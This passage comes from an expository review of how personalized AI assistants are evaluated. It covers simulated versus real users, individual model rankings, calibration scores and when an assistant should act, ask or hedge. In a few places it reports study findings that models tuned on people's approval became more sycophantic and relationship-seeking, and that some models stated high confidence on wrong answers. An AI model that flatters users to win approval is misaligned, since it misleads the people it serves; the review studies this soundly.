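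A better planted preference could test this explanation. A tester could simulate users who follow Ruth's rule, determine their choices from the text of each request instead of its embedding, and reverse a fifth of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. If RBD missed the rule, its null result on real people would be weak evidence about whether they have preferences like Ruth's.

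## Whether real users or simulated users supply the right answer

To score a prediction about the Vienna trip, a tester needs Ruth's answer. The tester can ask Ruth, ask a language model to play her, or write a scoring rule to stand in for her. Only Ruth can reveal that everyone's assumptions about her were wrong, but the other two options are much cheaper, and researchers use them far more. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* surveys 31 papers on personalization from a leading 2025 conference on language processing. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used language-model judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

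### Reward models as stand-ins for people

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, build each simulated user from ten existing reward models. The reward that user $i$ gives to response $y$ is

$$R_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \text{RM}_b(x, y)$$

Here $\text{RM}_b(x, y)$ is the score from reward model $b$, and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ gives to that model. The weights are random and add up to 1. In most experiments they are very uneven, so a typical user relies heavily on one or two of the ten models. Eight language models each answered 10,402 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, a user's favourite answer is the one with the highest reward.

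Users simulated with mixed reward models disagree more than users simulated by giving a language model a short description of a person. In populations of 1,000, one answer won a majority of the votes on about half of the prompts with the mixed reward models, and on close to 90% with the descriptions.

A scoring rule gives an exact answer to any new question with very little computation, so it is useful for checking whether a method can recover a preference from a few examples. It is much less useful for studying how one person's preferences change between situations. The ten reward models may all score the direct train higher when a prompt mentions a hip operation, but they would do so for every user. Users differ only in their weights, which stay the same in every situation. Low-rank reward models also assume fixed weights, so they fit these simulated users unusually well.

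Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to depict human behaviour faithfully. They compared their simulated users' responses to opinion surveys with those of Americans, and the distribution of the simulated users' answers matched the population slightly better than older language models' answers did. This result is about the population as a whole, and no simulated user corresponds to a particular person.

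Simulated users can also make a method look worse than it is. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) measured 13 features of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and randomly assigned each simulated user a like or dislike for each feature. After seeing ten of a user's choices, their personalized reward model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance. But the randomly assigned tastes were unrelated to anything else about the user, so a language model's general knowledge of people could not help predict them. For the Vienna trip, that knowledge may be the most useful thing the assistant has.

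In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used PersonalLLM's ten reward models as simulated users. Developers had trained each model on many people's pooled choices, so the models tended to agree. To leave some disagreement to learn from, the researchers kept only examples in which at least three of the ten departed from the majority. On these, their personalized model matched or beat a shared one in most cases. The researchers suspect that the advantage would be larger with real people, although the null result on PRISM pairs gives some reason to doubt this. The filtering makes personalization look more valuable than it would be in use, where an assistant also has to answer uncontroversial questions.

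### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, tested personalized models with the people they were personalized for. In 2023, the 1,500 PRISM participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, then held about five conversations each and rated answers from 21 models. Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of them again, from 52 countries, in September 2025. When shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 47% made some edits when invited to.

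Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after training on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The individually tuned model also had the ten artificial tokens learned from that participant's own ratings.
- The prompted model was an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama with the participant's demographic details in its prompt. For half of the participants, the prompt also contained a summary of their preferences that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.

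Participants went through four rounds, talking in turn about anything they liked, something connected to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The first three domains came from PRISM and the last was new. In each round, a participant typed one message, saw four answers in random positions, and picked a favourite. The participant then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them and naming the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

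| Model | First choice | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning alone produced about three quarters of the individually tuned model's advantage in ratings. The remaining 1.5-point difference between the two models was statistically significant. The difference in how often each model was the first choice narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the individually tuned model beat the pooled one in the final rankings only about 51% of the time.

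Prompting did worse than giving the model no information about the user. Kirk and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they used small open models and didn't optimize the prompts. The result is weak evidence about the leading assistants.

### Whether the advantage in the new domain was personal

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the models' advantages over the base model differed between emotional wellbeing and the other domains. They found no significant difference in first choices, rankings, ratings or prices, and concluded that the benefit of fine-tuning generalizes to the new domain.

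The estimates are too imprecise for much confidence in this. In ratings, the individually tuned model's advantage was 0.7 points smaller in the new domain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 points smaller to 2.3 points larger. The model could therefore have lost more than half of its roughly six-point advantage without the test detecting it.

Even an advantage that carried over completely might not be specific to the user. The pooled model also kept most of its estimated advantage in the new domain, though it had no information about who was talking to it. Suppose training taught both models to write longer, warmer answers, which nearly everyone likes when discussing their feelings. Ruth would then prefer the individually tuned model on a subject she had never discussed with it, even though it had carried over nothing specific to her.

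The better measure is the gap between the individually tuned model and the pooled one, which we can calculate for both kinds of domain from the reported estimates.

| Measure | Gap in familiar domains | Gap in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.09 times | 1.21 times |
| Odds of being ranked best after the conversation | 1.07 times | 1.01 times |

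The personal part seems to grow in first choices and almost disappear in final rankings. We would expect noise to produce this pattern when the gaps are this small, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anything personal carried over.

The gap is also an imperfect measure. Some of it could come from adding any ten tokens, not specifically the participant's own, because no participant saw a model with another participant's tokens. The gap could also understate how much of the benefit is personal. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may already be slightly personalized, because people who ask similar questions may have similar tastes, which the model can learn from the questions.

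Moving to emotional wellbeing is also a fairly modest change of situation. PRISM let people talk about anything, so some had probably discussed their feelings before, and judging a chatbot's answers is the same task in every domain. Nobody had to weigh two values against each other, as Ruth does for the Vienna trip.

### How much of the preference was for longer answers

The first answers from both tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would give them about 1.25 times the base model's odds ($1.57^{0.49}$), and the prompted model's 44 fewer would give it about 0.82 times.

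The actual figures were 1.46 for the individually tuned model, 1.31 for the pooled one and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length could therefore explain nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage, most of the pooled model's advantage, and a little over half of the individually tuned model's. This is a rough calculation from averages, but Kirk and colleagues' adjustment for length gave a similar result. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

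They take the remaining advantage as a sign that the individual tokens captured preferences beyond length. That may be right, and length doesn't explain the small gap between the two tuned models, because their first answers were equally long. But most of the remaining advantage was over the base model, and that could come from any quality people generally like.

### How well GPT-4o stood in for the participants

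Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details and their descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

The simulated users recovered the overall ranking almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 when they read the real conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. But these correlations compare only four models, so having one clear loser and two clear winners raises them considerably. The simulated users who read the real conversations also put the pooled model ahead of the individually tuned one, so a developer who relied on them would have got the main question about personalization wrong.

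To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
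| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulated user who read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 78% | 68.8% |

The last row is the consistency ceiling. It compares two judgments that each participant made in the same sitting, so participants would probably have agreed with themselves less if the judgments had been a few weeks apart.

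Predicting the same ranking for every participant works better than using simulated users who held their own conversations, and nearly as well as using simulated users who read the real ones. This baseline ranks the individually tuned model first, followed by the pooled, base and prompted models. In the human data, the higher-ranked model in each pair won between 51% and 65% of the time, or 59% on average, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.18. The baseline does have an advantage, because it uses data on how people ranked the models overall.

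Position bias helps explain how the simulated users could be right on average but wrong about individuals. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. Real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so the bias cancels out over hundreds of rankings but still distorts each one.

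The simulated users also changed the conversations the models had to respond to. They tended to bring up stock topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion or recent news. They flattered the models more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy on a ten-point scale against 1.2 for real users, and the models flattered them more in return. Their conversations were especially alike on emotional wellbeing, where real people's varied most, so a tester using simulated users to study this new domain would have seen a much narrower range of conversations.

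GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues say their simple method doesn't show what better simulators can do. Park and colleagues' twins, which used long interviews and a much newer model, matched the people they represented considerably more closely. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also gives the simulator more information. For 32 trained annotators, it supplies their past judgments, the reasons they gave afterwards, and records of how they used the interface.

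Even with better information about Ruth's past, a model playing her has to infer her choice for Vienna from her history, which is the same ability the tester wants to measure in the assistant. If both models make the same plausible guess, the assistant gets full marks whether or not Ruth would agree. A simulated user can therefore expose obvious failures with little effort and show that the assistant agrees with another model's picture of Ruth, but it can't confirm a prediction that goes beyond her history.

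In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, a language-model judge and real users disagreed about a system that suggests ways to tailor a research report to its reader. The judge, which was given a synthetic user's research papers, preferred the system's personalized suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real researchers who tried an early version liked both kinds of suggestion about equally, although all five preferred the finished personalized reports. Later interviews with 21 researchers uncovered nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise.

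### Individual rankings from Chatbot Arena

Real people's answers create a different problem, because a few noisy choices can look like an unusual taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall ranking. They scored the models with Elo ratings, which raise the winner's score and lower the loser's after each vote, and with the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once.

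The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings. With the Bradley–Terry model, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people, and that the Bradley–Terry model may capture individual preferences better.

Noise is at least as good an explanation for the second figure. Some users had cast only 25 votes. If these covered 20 models, each model appeared 2.5 times on average, and a single vote could move it far up or down the ranking. Bradley–Terry scores are especially unstable with so little data, because a model that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting score unless the analyst adds a correction. With so few votes, even people with the same tastes would get quite different rankings.

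Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations differed from zero, which doesn't separate taste from noise. A more informative test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If a user's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble other users' rankings, the user probably has stable tastes.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict a user's scores for the models from the topics and writing style of their questions. Its error was lower than the error from predicting the average scores, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real. But the researchers tested the network on only 18 users and chose its design by its performance on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

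Collecting more votes from each person reduces this noise, but with a fixed budget it also means asking fewer people. Suppose a tester measures a model's accuracy with $m$ people who answer $n$ questions each. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\text{variance within people}}{n} + \text{variance between people}\right)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the same expression. Asking each person more questions shrinks only the first term, while adding people shrinks both. Suppose the variance is 0.20 within people and 0.01 between them. A thousand answers from ten people give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while one answer each from a thousand people gives 1.4. A personalization test can't collect only one answer per person, because it needs enough answers from each to build a history and check for consistency. But results from a handful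 of heavy users may not hold for other people.

### Whether immediate approval is the right target

Even when Ruth answers for herself, the answer depends on how and when the tester asks. In *PRISM-X*, two ways of measuring a participant's preference agreed on the best model only about 65% of the time. Participants' behavior, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their stated preference 30% to 39% of the time.

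Immediate approval can also reward the wrong qualities. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the models' answers on ten-point scales. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as a companion rather than a tool). They also scored 0.46 points higher for specificity.

With length held constant, participants' ratings of a model rose by 2.3 for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models suggests that specificity contributed about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These estimates are rough because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that much of what people rewarded was useful, and that a model trained on their approval also learned to flatter them.

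Ruth could give an assistant a high rating for agreeing that two train changes will be no trouble for her father. She would find out whether that was true when they reached the second platform, long after she had rated the answer.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had 992 participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a detailed survey, and a control group's had no personal information.

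People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, and found it more competent and useful. Personalization made no significant difference to any of these ratings, although participants clearly noticed it. In a study without a control group, it would have been easy to mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of personalization.

After the first day, participants in both personalized groups said they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than those in the control group. By the fifth day, the gap between the survey group and the control group had shrunk by about half. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalize, so the wording of those instructions may explain part of the effect.

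Some effects would never appear in a rating of the chatbot. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. The number of personal details people shared also grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group didn't report more intimate conversations.

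The study didn't measure whether the advice was good or whether the chatbot predicted what people wanted, and five days is still short. But it does give testers a reason to collect more than one kind of answer. For the Vienna trip, a tester could ask Ruth which train she wants when she sees the tickets, then ask whether she would book it again after she and her father get home. The second answer is also imperfect, because it will partly depend on whether the trains ran on time.

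## Confidence scores and the errors that accuracy hides

Suppose two assistants each predict 100 of Ruth's choices in new situations, and both get 70 right. One gives every prediction a confidence of 70%, and the other gives every prediction 95%. Their accuracy is the same, but the difference in confidence matters if Ruth lets an assistant book by itself whenever it is at least 90% sure. The first would leave every booking to her, while the second would make all 100 and get 30 wrong.

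### Four ways to score confidence

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, then over $N$ predictions

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The 70% assistant scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the 95% assistant scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. An assistant that flipped a coin between two tickets and always reported 50% would score 0.25. The 95% assistant therefore scores worse than the coin-flipping one, even though it is right more often.

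Log loss, which reward models minimize in training, punishes confident mistakes harder:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ y_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - \hat{p}_i) \big]$$

The average log loss is about 0.61 for the 70% assistant, 0.93 for the 95% assistant and 0.69 for the coin. A mistake made with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum and one made with 99.99% adds 9.2, so a few extreme errors can decide the result. The penalty at 100% is infinite, so testers cap the confidences. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) caps them at 99.9%. The choice of cap can affect which model looks better. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes those two mistakes almost equally, at 0.98 and 1.00, although predictions made with 99.99% confidence should be wrong only one hundredth as often as those made with 99%.

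Both scores reflect how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and how well it tells easy cases from hard ones. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't prove that calibration has improved, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

Calibration error isolates the honesty of the numbers. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

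$$\text{Calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{|I_b|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(I_b) - \text{conf}(I_b) \big|$$

$I_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. More seriously, the coin, like the 70% assistant, has a calibration error of zero, because it is right half the time and its confidence is always 50%.

The risk-coverage curve measures whether a model can tell easy cases from hard ones. The tester sets a confidence threshold, lets the model answer only above it, and records

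$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{Risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the curve. Suppose another assistant also gets 70 of 100 cases right, but reports 90% confidence on 50 cases and 50% on the other 50. It gets 45 of the first group right and 25 of the second. If it answers only the first group, it covers half of the cases with a risk of 10%.

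| Assistant | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 | 30% |
| Always reports 95% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Reports 90% or 50% | 70% | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0 | 10% |
| Flips a coin, reports 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |

The curve doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so it can't separate the 70% assistant from the 95% one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, note that any rescaling that keeps the confidences in the same order leaves the curve unchanged. A tester needs both the curve and one of the other scores.

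### Perfect calibration overall, and 40 points off for some users

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 100 users, always with 80% confidence. It is right for 90% of the 80 typical users and 40% of the 20 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is 10 points too low for the typical users and 40 points too high for the unusual ones. Predictions close to the average tend to fail for unusual users, who can't tell from the overall figure that the model is overconfident about them.

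The arithmetic is the same if we replace the typical users with familiar requests and the unusual users with new requests. Calibration reports should therefore give separate figures for each type of user and each degree of novelty. Each group also needs enough cases, because with only 20 unusual users, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

This kind of cancellation happens in real data. *SPECTRA* (2025) predicts how much users like different categories, such as film genres. On the MovieLens film ratings, its calibration error was 0.4 points overall, but 4.1 points for the most popular third of categories, 1.6 points for the middle third and 2.1 points for the least popular third.

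Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, looked for the same problem in judgments people disagree about, such as whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They grouped the judgments by the values behind them or by the raters' backgrounds, then fitted a line relating confidence to outcome for each group. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. Models trained only on majority verdicts had average slopes between 0.42 and 0.74 on five of six datasets. On the sixth, which contained preference pairs, the average slope was 1.13, but slopes varied widely between groups.

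Parappan and Henao's own method brought the average slopes to between 0.96 and 1.06. But it requires the group each judgment belongs to, and on some datasets that information comes from the rater's written explanation. An assistant has no such explanation before Ruth has chosen. When they trained the method on a few broad groups and checked ten narrower ones, confidence remained poorly calibrated for values that rarely came up in the data.

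### Calibration in a new situation

Developers can often fix overconfidence with a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by one constant fitted on cases with known answers. Dividing by about 3.5, for example, lowers 95% confidence to 70%. The correction is useful for Vienna only if it still works outside the situations those cases came from.

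Afrin and Shihab tested this with language-model judges that gave the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarizing. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another. For the eight small open models that served as judges in their main experiment, temperature scaling made the Brier score worse in 13% of transfers. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, made it worse in 34%. When they fitted the corrections on just 16 labelled cases from the new task, the figures fell to 9% and 12%.

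They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels from it, unless we assume something about how the domains are related. For example, Ruth could have the same history and make the same request in two possible worlds. In one, people like her take the direct train a quarter of the time, and in the other, three quarters of the time. The assistant has the same data in both, so it must report the same probability, which will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

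The assistant may know enough about people to favour one of the worlds, but only new answers can confirm that it has picked the right one. Sixteen of Ruth's hotel choices might be enough to check its confidence about hotels. But no tester has data on 16 trips she took with a convalescent father, so they would have to pool similar trips by other people, and the average could again hide the assistant's errors about Ruth.

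### Uncertainty in personalized reward models

Little research tests whether a personalized reward model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be wrong. Most recent work on uncertainty in reward models, including *RewardUQ* (2026) and *WildReward* (2026), treats all users alike. *RewardUQ* compares methods that put upper and lower bounds on a response's reward. *WildReward* shows that the gap between two responses' scores can serve as a measure of confidence, which differs from accuracy by under 3 points on average after rescaling.

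The main exception is *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Its method, VRF, represents each user as a best guess with a spread around it, and the spread narrows as the user makes more choices. VRF uses this to set the user's weights on several shared reward directions. If the directions disagree about a pair of responses, it moves the predicted probability towards 50%:

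$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the weighted average of the gaps between A and B along the directions, and $v$ is their weighted variance. Ruth's earlier weights were 0.8 for cheapness and 0.2 for comfort. The cheap train scores 2 higher on cheapness and 3 lower on comfort, so $\mu$ = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 and $v$ = 0.8 × (2 − 1)² + 0.2 × (−3 − 1)² = 4. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives the cheap train 73%. VRF gives it 65%, and this lower confidence is sensible because Ruth's values conflict.

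The table compares VRF with one reward model shared by all users.

| Data | Log loss, shared | Log loss, VRF | Calibration error, shared | Calibration error, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse simulated users | 0.258 | 0.175 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| PRISM | 0.686 | 0.635 | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training pairs per user | 0.757 | 0.686 | 13.5 points | 7.6 points |
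| Reddit summaries, 150 training pairs per user | 0.728 | 0.720 | 11.6 points | 12.2 points |

On the Reddit summaries, the shared model picked the preferred answer about 60% of the time, but its log loss was worse than the coin's 0.693. VRF was also worse than the coin in the last row. VRF did better on PRISM, where it got a little over 60% of pairs right. At that accuracy, a model that reported the same confidence every time could achieve a log loss of about 0.66 at best, so VRF's 0.635 suggests that it was more confident on easier pairs.

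The gain may have little to do with knowing the user. VRF makes predictions less extreme, and temperature scaling would do the same for the shared model, but the evaluation doesn't compare VRF with a shared model corrected this way. The calibration figures also combine users seen in training with new ones, and they don't separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

Li's May 2026 study of judges found a null result on subjective preferences. Li tested on six datasets, including PRISM, whether outside signs of reliability could show which comparisons deserve more weight. For PRISM, the best sign was the rater's English proficiency. Weighting by these signs changed the log loss by 0.0002 or less on four datasets and made predictions worse on the other two. Li didn't test whether confidence was right for individual users, but the result suggests that a developer can't get useful confidence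 about Ruth from general facts such as her English proficiency.

The study's main results, on benchmarks with agreed right answers, need more caution. On one benchmark, recalibrating a panel of judges raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, but calibration is meant to adjust confidence and rarely changes many verdicts. Most likely, the right answer carried the same label in nearly every pair, so the correction learned to choose that label. Storing preference pairs as "chosen" and "rejected" makes this mistake easy, and a tester can avoid it by randomly swapping the two answers in each pair before fitting anything.

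### Reading a confidence from a language model

A reward model produces a probability through the Bradley–Terry formula. With a language model, a tester has three main options.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Terven and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. They then compare its raw scores, $\ell$, for the words "True" and "False":

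$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta), \qquad z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from cases with known answers. This is cheap, but many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

A tester can get a stated confidence from any model by asking for a number, but the number can be badly wrong. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the right legal holding from a list or abstain if the list didn't contain it. When the right holding was missing, the model still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. The wording of the request also affects calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), judges were better calibrated when they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and could express doubt in their reasoning.

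Agreement across samples is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. This measure catches arbitrary guesses but misses consistent errors, as Terven and colleagues note. If an assistant has learned that Ruth always takes the cheapest train, it may recommend that train in 19 of 20 samples for a trip to Vienna with her father. The 95% agreement measures how consistently the model applies the rule, but not whether the rule fits this trip.

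### Digital twins that answered only when confident

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, used token probabilities to decide when a digital twin should answer for a person. Their 88 participants, all paid survey workers, gave demographic details and completed three surveys. GPT-4o then predicted each person's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The twin answered if the probability of the predicted number was above 75%, and otherwise the question went to the participant. To check the twins, participants also answered the questions the twins had answered, before seeing the predictions.

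| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 points |
| Left to the participant | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 points |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 points |

The twins' confidence scores helped separate better answers from worse ones, since dropping the least confident half cut the average error by a fifth. But the scores were too high. An answer on this scale can miss by at most 6 points, so if the twins had been exactly right 88.8% of the time, as their confidence implied, their average error would have been at most 0.112 × 6, or 0.67 points, but it was 0.97. If wrong answers missed by about two points on average, only about half of the twins' answers were exactly right.

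It is also unclear how much of the sorting was specific to each person. The twins may have been most confident on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and Chan and colleagues didn't compare them with the average answer. All the test questions came from the same six sets of topics as the training surveys, so the 75% threshold hasn't been tested in a new domain. Chan and colleagues also didn't report the error for different kinds of participant. This concerned one of the researchers they interviewed, who wanted twins to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others."

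### When answering beats abstaining

Chan and colleagues chose 75% because it seemed to balance accuracy against the number of questions answered. A threshold can instead come from what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer is worth $g$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining costs $a$. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering is better when $pg - (1 - p)c > -a$, or

$$p > \frac{c - a}{g + c}$$

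Terven and colleagues use a version in which a right answer earns $1 - \tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining scores zero. The threshold for answering is then $\tau$. At $\tau$ = 0.85, the assistant that always reports 70% abstains every time and scores zero. The one that always reports 95% answers every time and loses an average of 0.15 per case.

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and observes that recent proposals for fairer scoring don't check whether abstention works equally well for different groups. That check matters for personalization because a model could reach a good overall score by answering for typical users and abstaining for everyone else.

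Models don't reliably apply a confidence threshold themselves. When researchers raised the penalty for mistakes in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they still answered when that confidence was too low for the penalty. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the short factual questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Having separate software compare the confidence with the threshold is safer.

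The software still needs reliable confidence scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses labelled cases to set the confidence threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones. Terven and colleagues saw how much this matters when they trained a separate model to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On new trivia questions from the same collection, it released 30.9% of answers with a 14.5% error rate, while a simpler confidence filter released 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate. On a second collection of factual questions, the trained model still beat the filter but scored worse than abstaining every time.

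For the Vienna trip, the two possible mistakes have different costs. If the assistant buys the direct tickets and Ruth wanted the cheap ones, she loses €86. If it buys the cheap ones and she wanted the direct train, her father has to change trains, and we can suppose she would pay €200 to spare him that. Leaving the choice to her takes about €10 worth of her time. Let $p$ now be the probability that she wants the direct train. Buying the direct tickets is better than leaving the choice to her only if $(1 - p)$ × 86 is less than 10, so $p$ must be above 88%. Buying the cheap ones is better only if $p$ × 200 is less than 10, so $p$ must be below 5%. If the assistant reports 90% when the true figure is 50%, it will buy the direct tickets at an expected loss of €43 to save her €10 worth of time.

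## Whether an assistant acts, asks or holds back when it is unsure

An assistant rarely tells Ruth how sure it is. Its confidence shows in what it does, for example whether it lists only cheap trains or asks her a question first. A tester therefore doesn't need a numerical confidence score to check whether an assistant's behaviour fits the evidence about a user.

Suppose Ruth has always asked for the cheapest train and now remarks that changing trains is getting tiring. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Meta, distinguishes five strategies the assistant could use:

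- Act on the known preference, by showing her the cheapest train.
- Ask an open question, such as what matters most to her on this trip.
- Confirm the preference before using it, by asking whether she still wants the cheapest train.
- Hedge, by showing her a cheap train and a direct one.
- Revise, by telling her that her priorities seem to have changed and starting with direct trains.

Whether an assistant should act, ask or hold back depends on the evidence for the user's preference. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it.

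### What people preferred

Dey and colleagues used 500 dialogues in five languages to find out which strategy people want in each state. Three annotators read each dialogue and chose between replies that followed different strategies.

| State of the preference | Act | Ask | Confirm | Hedge | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
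| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

The researchers then tried all 15 ways of splitting the five strategies into a preferred and a rejected group, and kept the split that best fitted these choices. Under this rule, when a preference is established, only acting is acceptable. When it is uncertain, asking, confirming and hedging are acceptable. When it has been revised, every strategy except acting is acceptable. Strategy calibration is the share of replies whose main strategy is acceptable.

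The annotators agreed much more about when the assistant should stop acting than about what it should do instead. For uncertain preferences, they split almost evenly between asking, confirming and hedging. They were also reading other people's conversations, so they would not have had to answer the assistant's questions themselves.

### Choosing a good reply and writing one

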